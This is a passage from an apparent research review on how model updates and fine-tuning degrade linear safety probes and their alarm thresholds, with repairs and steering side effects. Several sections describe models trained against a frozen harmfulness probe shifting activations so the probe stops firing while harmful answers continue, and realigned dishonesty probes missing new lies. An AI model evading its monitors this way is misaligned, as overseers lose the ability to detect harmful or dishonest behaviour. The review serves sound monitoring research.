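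Some researchers measure drift by the angle between the old and new directions for a property. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports that harmful fine-tuning rotated the directions related to harmfulness by 54.4° on average, and that a defence applied during training reduced this to 20.4°. It is hard to tell from these angles how much accuracy a probe would lose. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) trained ten probes for toxic language on different samples from one unchanged model, and the average cosine similarity between any two was only 0.25, an angle of about 76°. Many different directions can separate the same two classes, so a large angle doesn't prove that the model has changed.

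### Can operators tell in advance which probes will fail?

Testing every probe after every update takes time, so Duan tried to predict the losses beforehand. Duan used standard statistical models, such as random forests, with inputs available before the update: its type, the monitor, the layer, the probe's original accuracy, and measurements of the original activations, such as the distance between the average positive and negative example. Duan scored the predictions by Spearman correlation, which is 1 when the predicted and actual losses have the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. Duan compared the models with a lookup table of average losses, such as the average for a given monitor at a given layer.

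| Left out of the predictor's training data | Best lookup table | Best predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| One family of updates | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| One monitor | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| One model | 0.64 | 0.67 |

Duan had required an improvement of at least 0.05 in two of the four tests, and the predictor achieved this in three. When operators can re-test only 30% of their probes, the predictor finds up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than the alternatives do.

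The two best results overstate how well the method works. When Duan left out the LoRA adapters, the training data still included merged versions of the same adapters, which fail in almost exactly the same cells. The predictor did worst on a model it had not seen, which is where an operator might need it most, although with only two models it had little to learn from. Most of its success comes from simple facts about the update, monitor and layer. In a separate comparison, these gave a correlation of 0.67, and adding all the other measurements raised it to 0.70. Duan recommends using the predictions to decide which probes to test first, not to replace testing.

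### Repairing a probe without new labels

Duan's repair keeps the probe unchanged and converts the new model's activations back into the old form. The operator runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, then fits a matrix A that maps each new activation h as closely as possible to the corresponding old one. The probe then scores Ah instead of h. All probes at the same layer share one matrix.

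In the earlier example of a 90-degree rotation, the fitted matrix rotates the activations back and raises the harmful prompt's score from 0 back to 1.0. In the erasure example, harmful and safe prompts end up with the same activations, so no matrix can separate them. Successful realignment is therefore further evidence against erasure.

Applying the matrix A to the activations h before the probe w adds almost no computation at run time, because w · (Ah) equals (Aᵀw) · h. The operator can compute Aᵀw once and use it as the new probe.

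Duan tested the method on 216 cells, of which 105 needed no repair. The method repaired the other 111: 51 for privacy, 27 for harmfulness, 24 for high stakes and 9 for refusal-compliance. A probe counted as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUROC or ended above 0.70. This criterion was generous, but the results were much better than it required. Realigned privacy probes reached an AUROC of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update, and harmfulness probes reached 0.954 to 0.958, compared with 0.951. The probes got much worse when Duan shuffled the pairs or used a random rotation, so the benefit came from matching each prompt's activations. A realigned probe can still have the wrong false-alarm rate at its old threshold.

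Realignment helps most when the original labelled prompts are gone, or when another organisation built the probe and never shared them. A team that still has the prompts can run them through the new model and train a new probe without paying for new labels.

Realigning a probe carries another risk, which Duan's prompt monitors don't reveal. Suppose a probe detects whether the chatbot itself is being dishonest, and a fix makes it honest on some prompts where it used to lie. The matrix learns to map the new, honest activations to the old, dishonest ones, so the realigned probe may keep flagging answers that are now honest. If an update instead made the chatbot lie where it used to be honest, the realigned probe could miss the new lies for the same reason. When a probe monitors the model's own behavior, the operator would therefore need to fit the matrix on prompts where that behavior had not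 changed.

### Probes that carry over to another model

Bakker and Louizos train the probe on angles, so they don't need old activations. They choose a few hundred example texts as anchors and describe each input by the angles between its activations and those of the anchors. With 300 anchors, each input becomes a list of 300 angles, however large the model is. In their main version, they first join the activations from all layers into one long vector, so they don't have to match layers between models.

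These angles stay the same if an update rotates all activations together or multiplies them by the same factor, but they can change if it adds the same vector to all of them. For example, an input at (0.6, 0.8) makes an angle of 53° with an anchor at (1, 0). If an update subtracts 0.3 from the first number of both, the angle grows to 69°. Anchoring should therefore protect a probe better against rotation and uniform scaling than against this kind of shift.

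Anchoring only slightly lowers a probe's performance on a single unchanged model. For detecting unsafe exchanges, standard probes scored 96.5 and 88.6 points of AUROC on two datasets, and anchored probes scored 94.9 and 87.5. Bakker and Louizos then applied an anchored probe from one model to a different one without retraining, choosing the source model by how well its probe transferred to other models. The transferred probes scored 86.4 and 83.6. Standard probes swapped between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, whose activations have the same number of entries, did no better than chance.

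Anchored probes also kept more of their accuracy than standard probes after fine-tuning and quantisation. This result is the closest to the problem an operator faces when updating a model, but it covers only one monitor and two sizes of the same model family.

The method failed badly in other tests. Probes that predict whether a model will solve a mathematics problem scored 52.4 when transferred to GPT-OSS-20B, hardly better than guessing, while probes trained on that model scored about 78.5. On one set of questions about common misconceptions, every probe transferred to Llama-3.2-3B scored near chance, although a probe trained on the model itself did well. In both cases, the model's activations contained the information, but the transferred probes missed it. An operator would still need some labelled examples from the new model to check whether a transferred probe works.

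### When the probe supplies the training signal

The probes discussed so far were not used in training. If a team makes a probe's score a training target, whether the probe still works afterwards seems to depend on how the score is used in training.

Wehner and Fritz tried two ways of using probes to train Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training, which they asked to respond to toxic online comments. The first was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make preferred responses more likely than rejected ones. They generated five responses to each of 10,000 comments and used either a text classifier or one or more probes to pick the best and worst. The second was supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on toxic comments, which normally makes the model more toxic, with the probe's score added to the training loss as a penalty. Afterwards they tested the probes used in training,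 other frozen probes held out of training, and newly trained ones.

| Training | Toxic responses | AUROC, probes used in training | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, new probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier chooses | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe chooses | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes choose | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| SFT, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
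| SFT, penalty from one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| SFT, penalty from ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

Before training, 22% to 23% of responses were toxic. DPO reduced this substantially, and the probes used to choose the responses still worked afterward. Surprisingly, the probes did worst when the text classifier alone was used to choose responses. Wehner and Fritz suggest that choosing responses by probe score pushes the model to preserve the features that the score depends on.

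The held-out probes scored 0.866 on the same model where the new probes scored 0.770. If an old linear probe can still separate the responses that well, the information must be there in linear form, and the new probes failed to detect it, perhaps because they were trained on too few toxic responses. The 0.770 therefore may not be a counterexample to Duan's finding that new probes recover nearly everything. Wehner and Fritz also ran each experiment only once and call their results noisy. Their toxicity rates come from 100 prompts, so the difference between 14% and 15% is a single response.

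*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests the penalty method on larger models. Its experiments on harmful requests use Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusal direction ablated. The researchers trained a probe on 750 harmful and 750 harmless responses, then fine-tuned the model to lower the probe's score on the responses it generated. A second term in the loss discouraged changes on ordinary instructions. They either froze the probe or kept training it as the model changed.

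With a frozen probe, the penalty fell to zero while the models continued to give harmful answers. Their score on StrongREJECT, which measures how much harmful help a response contains, stayed above 0.40. The activations had shifted, lowering the probe's scores for harmful and harmless responses together until both were on the safe side of the fixed boundary. This was enough to eliminate the penalty, which applied to every response and had no term for keeping the two groups apart. The frozen probe no longer detected harmful responses, although a newly trained probe still reached an AUROC of 0.88 on Mistral and 0.90 on Llama, about the same as before.

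When the researchers kept updating the probe, a translation helped only briefly, and harmful answers became much less common. Newly trained probes scored 0.85 to 0.90 on the resulting models, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the originals. The models rarely refused outright. When asked how to make a bomb, one model gave a recipe for a "bomb dish", and a new probe still gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". Mistral often produced disrupted text instead of an answer.

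*Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, compares frozen probes with probes updated or trained from scratch at every step. It reaches the same conclusions as the longer study, including the translation past a fixed boundary. The designs are so similar that both papers may describe the same project, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation. But the ICML paper reports that a new probe could separate harmful from harmless activations at every layer, whereas the longer study found some later layers harder to monitor when the probe had been retrained from scratch throughout.

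The apparent conflict with Wehner and Fritz over frozen probes mostly reflects different methods. In their DPO experiments, the probe was used only to choose between finished responses, so training never optimized the activations directly against it. Their SFT experiments did, but this reduced toxic responses only from 38% to 35%. They too suspect that the scores fell while their order stayed much the same. AUROC measures only the order of the scores, so the high values in their table don't show that the probes would still raise alarms at their old thresholds.

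Keeping a second probe out of training offers some protection. If training shifts all activations along the first probe's direction and lowers its scores by 1, the scores of a second probe of equal length, with a cosine similarity of 0.25 to the first, fall by only 0.25. Ordinary probes for the same property can differ that much, as Wehner and Fritz's ten did, but a particular pair may not.

The September study also trained Qwen3-14B against probes for dishonesty. The model's honesty score on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. New probes still detected dishonesty with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, but only on data like that used to train them. On MASK, detection was already weak before the fine-tuning, with an AUROC of 0.73, and fell only slightly after it, to between 0.69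 and 0.72.

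## Can an alarm threshold fail while the usual accuracy measure stays the same?

Suppose a probe's scores for benign prompts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An operator who wants a 1% false alarm rate sets the threshold at 2.33. An update that adds 0.5 to every score raises that rate to 3.4%, and one that adds 1 raises it to 9.2%. For a company with 99,000 benign requests a week, weekly false alarms would rise from 990 to about 3,400 or 9,100.

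Suppose the harmful scores are also normally distributed, with mean 2.85 and standard deviation 1, so that 70% of them reach the threshold before the update.

| Added to every score | Benign prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.04% | 32% | 0.978 |
| −0.5 | 0.24% | 51% | 0.978 |
| 0 | 1% | 70% | 0.978 |
| +0.5 | 3.4% | 85% | 0.978 |
| +1 | 9.2% | 94% | 0.978 |

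Small shifts have large effects because the threshold sits in the thin upper tail of the benign scores, where the number of prompts grows quickly towards the middle. With a looser threshold, the same shift multiplies false alarms by less. If the operator had accepted a 5% false alarm rate, adding 0.5 to the scores would raise it to 12.6%, which is 2.5 times the target instead of 3.4 times.

An upward shift can also look like an improvement. A team that tested only harmful prompts after the update would find that the probe caught 85% of them instead of 70%, and might not notice that false alarms had more than tripled.

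### Eighteen measurements on public models

Shire and Kim measured how much real updates move this operating point. They trained a linear probe on the older version of a model to detect harmful prompts, then applied the probe and its 1% threshold unchanged to the newer version. Each probe was trained on 4,000 labelled prompts. It used activations averaged over each prompt's tokens, from the layer where it ranked prompts best on the old model. They used separate prompts to set the threshold and to test it.

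The study tested 16 updates between publicly available models of up to 9 billion parameters. It tested two of them on a second collection of prompts as well, giving 18 cells, each pairing an update with a prompt collection. The first phase has nine cells from seven updates. Six of these updates turned a base model into a chat model, and the seventh replaced the Llama 3 base model with Llama 3.1. The second phase has nine updates: four new releases of chat models, and five single steps in the post-training of OLMo-2 and Tulu-3.

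In the first phase, the threshold failed closed in eight of nine cells, meaning that its false-alarm rate at least doubled. In the second, it failed closed in two cells and failed open in one, with the rate falling to half or less. These are some of the 18 results:

| Update | False-alarm rate, new ÷ old | Harmful prompts caught, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to chat | 17.4 | 0.396 → 0.791 | 0.917 → 0.911 |
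| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 0.413 → 0.681 | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to chat | 1.6 | 0.371 → 0.427 | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to first training stage | 5.9 | 0.710 → 0.898 | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| OLMo-2-7B, last training stage | 1.06 | 0.831 → 0.835 | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 0.738 → 0.365 | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The largest rise was for Mistral-7B, where the false-alarm rate went from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The ratio in the table differs slightly from the ratio of these two rates because it is averaged over many random splits of the prompts.) AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in each of the 18 cells, and none of the 18 probes was stale by Duan's AUROC criteria.

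Detection improved in all ten cells that failed closed, but the Mistral probe's extra detections came from a threshold that was accidentally too loose. When Shire and Kim moved the threshold back to 1% false alarms, the probe caught 0.351 of harmful prompts, slightly fewer than the 0.396 it caught before the update.

The single failure in the other direction is more worrying. After Mistral's chat model went from version 0.1 to 0.2, the probe caught about half as many harmful prompts as before, though its AUROC fell by only 0.004. That release also changed two settings that control how the model handles word positions and long inputs, so the new weights may not be the only cause. We can't tell from one case how common such failures are.

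A false-alarm test on ordinary prompts can mislead a company that wants fewer mistaken refusals, because the prompts that matter most to it are safe ones that sound harmful. After Microsoft's Phi-3-mini became Phi-3.5-mini, the probe flagged ordinary benign prompts only 1.17 times as often as before, but it flagged the safe prompts in XSTest that sound harmful 2.18 times as often. In a middle layer of Mistral-7B, the update from the base model to the chat model raised the share of these XSTest prompts that the probe flagged from 5.3% to 48%.

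The operator would not have detected the problem from a general comparison of the activations either. Shire and Kim computed centred kernel alignment, a similarity index that equals 1 when two sets of activations are identical apart from rotation and scale. Between the base models of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, the index was at least 0.993 at every layer they tested, yet the false-alarm rate roughly tripled.

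### How much weight the counts can bear

Turning a base model into a chatbot may well damage a monitor more than updating an existing chatbot does. Shire and Kim found eight failures out of nine in the first case and three out of nine in the second, but this doesn't settle the question, because other things besides the kind of update changed between their two phases. They also cite a concurrent anonymous submission, which found that updates to an already post-trained model moved a frozen threshold less than updates to its base model did.

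In the first phase, both versions of each model received the bare prompt, even though chat models are designed for prompts wrapped in a template. In the second phase, each chat model received prompts in its own template. The second phase also used different splits of prompts and selected its updates by a rule fixed in advance, while no written rule survives for how updates were selected in the first phase.

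The way a probe reads the prompt matters. When Shire and Kim rebuilt the second-phase probes to use only the last position of the template, three cells failed open and none failed closed. Some rebuilt probes also used a different layer, so position may not explain all of the difference. Still, an operator who looks up an update in Shire and Kim's table can't assume that a different probe on the same model will fail in the same direction.

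A threshold set to flag 1% of benign prompts also depends considerably on chance. With 1,000 benign prompts, it depends on roughly the tenth-highest score, and sampling alone gives the resulting false-alarm rate a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. Shire and Kim therefore repeated each measurement on 1,000 random splits. In four of the ten cells that failed closed, the central 95% of results included cases where the false-alarm rate less than doubled.

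Another test checked whether the threshold missed its target by clearly more on the updated model than on the old one. On one of the two prompt collections, it did for two of seven updates at the 1% target and for six of seven at 5%, where the threshold depends on more prompts. So the rises of sixfold or more at 1% are solid, but the twofold ones are individually doubtful, even though most of them point the same way.

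At a 5% target, five of the 18 cells failed closed and one failed open. The five that no longer counted as failures had ratios between 2.1 and 3.2 at the 1% target and between 1.6 and 1.8 at 5%. This is about what one would expect from the arithmetic, and it means the number of failures depends partly on the cutoff used to define them.

Shire and Kim ruled out hardware differences as the explanation. When they ran identical Mistral weights on two types of graphics processor, the activations differed slightly at 16 of 17 layers, but the false-alarm rate changed by less than 0.3%. The damage also isn't limited to linear probes, since a small neural network used in place of the linear probe failed closed in seven of the nine first-phase cells.

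Shire and Kim registered many of their predictions by committing them to their own dated repository rather than filing them with a public registry. Of 107 predictions, 69 held, 24 failed, five found no support, three were refuted, and six had no clear verdict or were withdrawn. Seventeen of the 69 were algebraic identities or checks on the study's own machinery, which makes that total less impressive. In at least 16 of the 24 failures, they had predicted a larger effect than the data showed. They did not predict the counts of eight in nine and three in nine, and they chose the cutoffs of doubling and halving after seeing the first scores.

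### Shift and spread

An update can widen or narrow the distribution of scores as well as shift it. In the normal example, adding 0.5 to every benign score raises false alarms to 3.4%. If the standard deviation also grows from 1 to 1.2, the threshold lies (2.33 − 0.5) / 1.2 = 1.52 standard deviations above the new mean, and 6.4% of benign prompts reach it.

Shire and Kim asked whether these two changes are enough to explain what happened to the false-alarm rate. Write μ₀ and σ₀ for the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ for the same quantities after it. Their two-moment model takes each old score x and moves it to

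x̃ = μ₁ + (x − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀

and then counts how many of the moved scores reach the old threshold. It keeps the shape of the old distribution and changes only its position and width. If the count matches the real false-alarm rate on the new model, nothing else about the update mattered much for the benign prompts.

For the second phase, they registered the prediction that the two-moment model's estimate would be within a factor of 1.5 of the real change in at least 80% of cells. It was that close in 90.5% of 63 cells, which covered nine updates at several layers each. A simpler version that used only the shift in the mean was that close in 73%. Many of the cells had barely changed, though, which made them easy to predict. Among the 22 that had changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the two-moment model was close enough in 17 and the simpler version in nine.

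The contrast was sharper in the first phase, where more cells had moved. The two-moment model was close in 103 of those 120 cells, and the shift alone in only 32. So most real updates do more than shift all scores by the same amount. The two-moment model can't forecast the false-alarm rate, because it needs the new scores of the same prompts whose rate it explains.

The same idea gives a practical check. The operator keeps the benign prompts that originally set the threshold T, runs them through the new model, and computes

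G = Q((T − μ₁)/σ₁) / Q((T − μ₀)/σ₀)

where Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. G estimates how many times larger the false-alarm rate has become. In the example with the wider spread, it is 0.064/0.01 = 6.4. The check raises a warning when G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. It needs no new labels, because the operator already knows that the stored prompts are benign.

Shire and Kim tested the check on 156 combinations of update, prompt collection and layer from the first phase. On an average split, about 103 of these were damaged, meaning that the false-alarm rate on other benign prompts had doubled or halved. They compared the check with a rule based on Duan's AUROC criteria, a direct count of stored prompts above the threshold, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard test for any difference between two distributions.

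| Method | Damaged cells flagged | Undamaged cells left unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Estimated-rate check (G) | 0.918 | 0.898 |
| Direct count | 0.936 | 0.886 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 0.966 | 0.543 |

The AUROC rule flagged two cells, both correctly, but missed nearly all the cells it should have flagged. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gives false warnings because it also reacts to changes among low scores that are unrelated to the threshold.

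The direct count does about as well as the estimate and is easier to understand. The estimate is more useful when the stored set is small, because every prompt contributes to the mean and standard deviation, while a count at 1% depends on the few prompts near the top. With 200 stored prompts, only two would normally lie above the threshold. At that size, the estimate separated damaged from undamaged cells better than the count did, as Shire and Kim had predicted.

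The headline figures of 0.918 and 0.898 have no registered prediction and no margin of error. The check also worked less well for some models. In Qwen2.5-7B, it missed about two thirds of the damaged layers, though there were few of them.

### Does safety training move the threshold more?

Public releases differ in so many ways that comparing them reveals little about which kind of training causes the damage. Shire and Kim therefore fine-tuned a single model, Mistral-7B base, with low-rank adapters on three datasets. Alpaca contains general instructions, while HH-harmless and PKU-SafeRLHF both focus on harmlessness. They used the same settings for each dataset and trained for 25, 100 or 400 steps.

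After 25 training steps, the false-alarm rate missed its 1% target by an average factor across layers of 1.6 with Alpaca, 10 with PKU-SafeRLHF and 14 with HH-harmless. After 100 steps, the factors were 1.4, 4.6 and 6.7. At the worst layer, PKU-SafeRLHF raised the rate to 21 times its target. Shire and Kim had registered a prediction that PKU-SafeRLHF would do more damage than Alpaca at all three training lengths, and it did.

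For all three datasets, the average miss was largest after only 25 training steps. This contradicts a second prediction, that longer training would do at least as much damage as shorter training. Developers therefore can't assume that keeping a fix short makes the monitor safer.

Even a small overlap with the probe's direction can matter if the shift in activations is long. At the layer chosen for the probe, safety training moved the average benign activation almost perpendicular to the probe's direction, with a cosine between 0.035 and 0.059, only about two to four times the overlap typical of two random directions. After 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, the shift had a length of 51, in units of the features' own standard deviations, and a cosine of 0.041, so the movement along the probe's direction was about 2.1. For Alpaca, the length was 29 and the cosine −0.0013, so the movement was about −0.04.

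Shire and Kim offer the interpretation that safety training pushes benign prompts towards the side the probe classifies as harmful. If they are right, a fix that trains a model to refuse less might push the scores the other way and make the probe miss harmful prompts, though nobody has tested this.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Each result comes from a single training run, so the variation between runs is unknown. The HH-harmless data also contained some of the test prompts. Shire and Kim had removed conversations that opened with a test prompt, but 810 of the 6,400 conversations included one in a later message. They found no such overlap in PKU-SafeRLHF, so its comparison with Alpaca is more reliable.

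### When the model stops refusing

In the cases so far, nobody measured whether the updated model still refused harmful requests. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six chat models on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, after which the models refused almost nothing. This is the opposite of a fix, but it shows what happens to a frozen probe when the model's behaviour changes this much.

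Linear probes were trained at four depths of each original model to separate 200 harmful prompts from 200 benign ones, then applied to the fine-tuned models. Across 72 combinations of model, depth and training run, AUROC ranged from 0.750 to 0.995. Accuracy at the original decision threshold ranged from 0.50 to 0.95, and in 49 of the 72 combinations it was no higher than 0.60 (guessing would give 0.50). Accuracy tended to be lower where the average score had moved further (rank correlation −0.80).

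The scores seem to have fallen in at least some of these models. In a related test with 200 harmful and 100 benign prompts, the old boundary gave an accuracy of about one third at some layers of Tulu-3 and OLMo-2-7B. A probe that still ranks prompts well can only have accuracy this low if it classifies nearly every prompt as benign. So the models had begun to answer harmful requests, and the probes at these layers flagged almost none of them, even though AUROC remained fairly high.

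Lee and colleagues also explain why the ranking is so robust. Base models with no safety training separate the same harmful and benign prompts almost as well as the chat models made from them. Their AUROC is between 0.907 and 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 for the chat models at the same layers. Most of this separation therefore comes from learning to predict text, so it can remain after a model stops refusing.

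Their AUROC figures are somewhat inflated because they tested the frozen probes on the same prompts used to train them. On new prompts, the probes for Llama-3.1-8B scored between 0.824 and 0.942, and a classifier that used only the words scored 0.813.

### Moving the threshold back

The obvious repair is to keep the probe and choose a new threshold. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored benign prompts through each updated model and reset the threshold to flag the top 1% of their scores. This brought the average false-alarm rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine first-phase cells. Resetting the threshold doesn't guarantee the old detection rate, however. The probes then caught between 35% and 72% of harmful prompts, close to or above the old rate in every case except the two Mistral cells.

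The stored prompts have to resemble the benign requests the company receives. The concurrent submission that Shire and Kim cite found that resetting a threshold on benign inputs from a different population left the false-alarm rate off its target.

An operator who no longer has the stored prompts might try to use live traffic, but that goes wrong more easily. Shire and Kim compared several repairs, none of which needs new labels:

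| Repair | False-alarm rate ÷ target, first phase |
|---|---|
| New threshold from stored benign prompts | 0.98 to 1.02 |
| New threshold from fresh benign prompts | 0.96 to 1.02 |
| Threshold keeps its rank in live traffic, 1% of it harmful | 0.98 to 1.09 |
| The same, but the harmful share rises from 1% to 5% | 0.12 to 0.31 |
| Inputs rescaled using half harmful, half benign prompts | 1.01 to 1.71 |
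| Inputs rescaled using live traffic | 4.7 to 24.4 |

Keeping the threshold's rank means choosing the new threshold so that the same share of all requests, say 2%, scores above it after the update as before. This works while the mix of requests stays the same. If harmful requests become more common, they take up more of that 2%, the threshold rises, and the probe catches a smaller share of them.

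Rescaling adjusts the probe's inputs instead of its threshold. Before scoring a prompt, the probe subtracts each feature's average and divides by its standard deviation. Rescaling recomputes those averages from live traffic on the new model. The original averages came from a set of prompts that was half harmful, but live traffic is nearly all benign, so the new averages are much closer to the benign prompts' values. Subtracting them makes benign prompts look more harmful than they should. In eight of nine cells, rescaling was worse than doing nothing.

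Lee and colleagues also tried a new threshold, after much more drastic updates. They set it at the 95th percentile of the probe's scores on 100 benign prompts, aiming for a 5% false-alarm rate. On new prompts for Llama-3.1-8B, balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of harmful and benign prompts that a probe classifies correctly) rose from 0.602 to 0.713, which was only a partial repair. The actual false-alarm rates ranged from 4% to 9%.

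The new threshold made results worse at some layers. On a model fine-tuned on harmless data, it lowered balanced accuracy by 0.5 to 6.3 percentage points at all four depths. This is probably because the original boundary was fitted to both classes, while the new one is set only to meet a false-alarm rate. Replacing a boundary that still works can lower accuracy. This would matter less to a company that already set its threshold by false-alarm rate, as in Shire and Kim's study.

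Realignment repaired every stale probe in Duan's tests, as measured by AUROC. Duan also had a later repair step available, recalibrating the scores, but never needed it. A test based on AUROC would rarely show a need for recalibration, because recalibration normally keeps scores in the same order and so can't raise AUROC.

Duan doesn't specify how to fit the realignment maps, so Shire and Kim tried two methods and kept the old threshold. Ridge regression allows any linear map but penalises large entries, while Procrustes allows only a rotation or reflection after centring. They tested both methods on nine cases from each of the two phases and nine from their own fine-tuned models. The false-alarm rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with ridge regression and in 13 with Procrustes.

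In six of the nine second-phase cases, the update itself had changed the false-alarm rate by less than a factor of 1.5, so in those cases the ridge map seems to have broken thresholds that still worked. One possible reason is that penalised regression pulls its predictions towards the average, which would distort the tail where the threshold lies. Tests of this explanation gave mixed results. The researchers had predicted that at least six cases in every group of nine would stay off target. For the rotation, this prediction failed in two of the three groups because the rotation did better than expected.

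None of these probes was stale by Duan's criteria, so the experiment doesn't contradict Duan's finding that realignment can restore a probe's ranking. But it means that an operator who realigns a probe has to measure the false-alarm rate again before trusting the old threshold, and may well have to change it.

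## Do narrowly targeted fixes change other measured properties?

Besides checking that its probe still works, the company with the over-cautious chatbot would want to know whether a fix for false refusals also changes how well the chatbot does arithmetic, how readily it expresses uncertainty or how much it reveals about its training data. Much of the earlier research on such side effects concerns classifiers for images and tables of personal data.

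### Defences that affect other risks

Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, survey how a defence against one risk changes a model's exposure to others. They conjecture that overfitting and memorisation underlie these interactions. Overfitting is the gap between a model's accuracy on its training data and its accuracy on new data. Memorisation concerns a single training record i:

mem(i) = P(correct on i after training with i) − P(correct on i after training without i)

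Suppose a hospital's classifier gets a rare case right in 95% of the training runs that include it and in 30% of the runs that leave it out. The memorisation score for that case is the difference, 0.65. The classifier may still be as accurate on new patients as on the patients it was trained on, in which case a test for overfitting wouldn't reveal the memorisation.

Adversarial training is a defence against inputs that someone has altered slightly to fool a classifier. Developers generate such inputs and train the classifier to get them right. A possible side effect concerns membership inference, an attack that tries to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. It exploits differences between a model's outputs on records it trained on and its outputs on other records. The survey links both the defence and the attack to the same factors:

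| Factor | With effective adversarial training | Effect on membership inference |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between outputs on training records and other records | Larger | Easier |
| Size of the model | Larger | Easier |
| Size of the training set | Larger | Harder |
| Distance of training records from the decision boundary | Larger | Harder |
| Reliance on attributes that stay informative when the data change | Greater | Harder |

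In the experiments that Duddu and colleagues cite, adversarial training made membership inference easier. The first two rows explain why, but someone with only this table could just as well have predicted the opposite. The framework is therefore more useful for listing what to check than for predicting the result. It also classifies interactions only as increases or decreases in risk, without estimating their size. Still, Duddu and colleagues used it to conjecture two unexplored interactions, and their experiments supported both.

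Adversarial training can also make a classifier less fair, because it protects rare classes less well than common ones. The gap grows when many classes have few examples. A developer who measured only average robustness would see an improvement and miss the weaker protection for rare classes.

A single defence can have both harmful and beneficial side effects. Group fairness training makes a model's outputs more alike across groups such as men and women. Based on the factors in the survey, this should make it harder for an attacker to infer someone's sex or ethnicity from those outputs. But it also makes the model memorise some records from minority groups, which should make membership inference against those people easier. Other defences, such as fingerprinting, have no side effects on the model. Fingerprinting extracts a signature from a finished model so that its owner can recognise stolen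 copies. It involves no retraining, so accuracy and memorisation don't change.

Measuring these interactions used to require several tools. Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025), in *AMULET*, examined 11 software libraries and found none that could test how a defence against one risk affects another. Their library, Amulet, covers eight risks to security, privacy and fairness through a common interface. An engineer can train one classifier normally and another adversarially, then run the same membership inference attack on both. Amulet reports the AUROC and the share of training records the attack identifies at a 1% false-positive rate. The second figure matters because an attack that identifies a few records with near certainty can have an unremarkable AUROC.

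Amulet has gaps, such as having no defence against attribute inference. Waheed and colleagues extended it to a version of Llama-3.2-3B adapted to classify text. They used it to test how differentially private training, which adds noise to limit the influence of any one record, affects a model's vulnerability to hidden trigger words. The eight risks Amulet covers don't include false refusals or the failure of a frozen probe.

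### Steering one behaviour moves many others

Steering a language model adds a single direction to its activations and leaves the weights unchanged, so it looks like the narrowest kind of fix. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering one behaviour also changes others. They defined 67 behaviours, including initiative, thoroughness and disclosure of uncertainty, and found directions that reliably steered 47 to 52 of them in each of three models. They steered each behaviour at five strengths on 96 prompts, with four responses per prompt at each strength. A separate language model rated every response from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

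Steering one behaviour significantly changed the ratings of 22 others on average in Gemma-3-4B, 32 in Gemma-3-12B and 33 in Qwen2.5-7B. That is between a third and a half of the behaviour pairs tested. The typical significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points, and the largest in Gemma-3-4B exceeded one point. Steering along random directions moved the ratings by only about 0.007 points, so arbitrary disturbances to the activations don't explain the side effects.

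The other half to two thirds of pairs showed no significant effect, and some behaviours could be steered with far fewer side effects than others. In Gemma-3-4B, steering the model's initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while steering its detection of harmful intent affected nine. The experiment could not detect changes smaller than about 0.1 points, so the null results rule out large side effects but not small ones.

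One pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in the effects. Steering tended to make responses either more elaborate, with more initiative and explanation, or more terse. An operator who tracks ten behavioural scores could therefore see most of them move after a fix and infer several separate problems, when the model's responses had only become more elaborate. Length explained only part of this, accounting for at most 19% of the significant effects.

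Many effects also depended on which behaviour in a pair was steered. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose its uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had opposite signs like these.

The overlap between two steering directions can't predict this, because it is the same whichever direction comes first. But the direction that produces a behaviour need not be the one that best detects it. Suppose a model has these vectors, all of length 1:

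| | Direction that steers it | Direction that detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | (1, 0) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Disclosing uncertainty | (0, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) |

Steering either behaviour raises that behaviour's reading by 0.8. Steering thoroughness also raises the reading for disclosing uncertainty by 0.6, while steering disclosure lowers the reading for thoroughness by 0.6. The two steering directions are perpendicular, so a developer who compared only the directions would expect no side effects.

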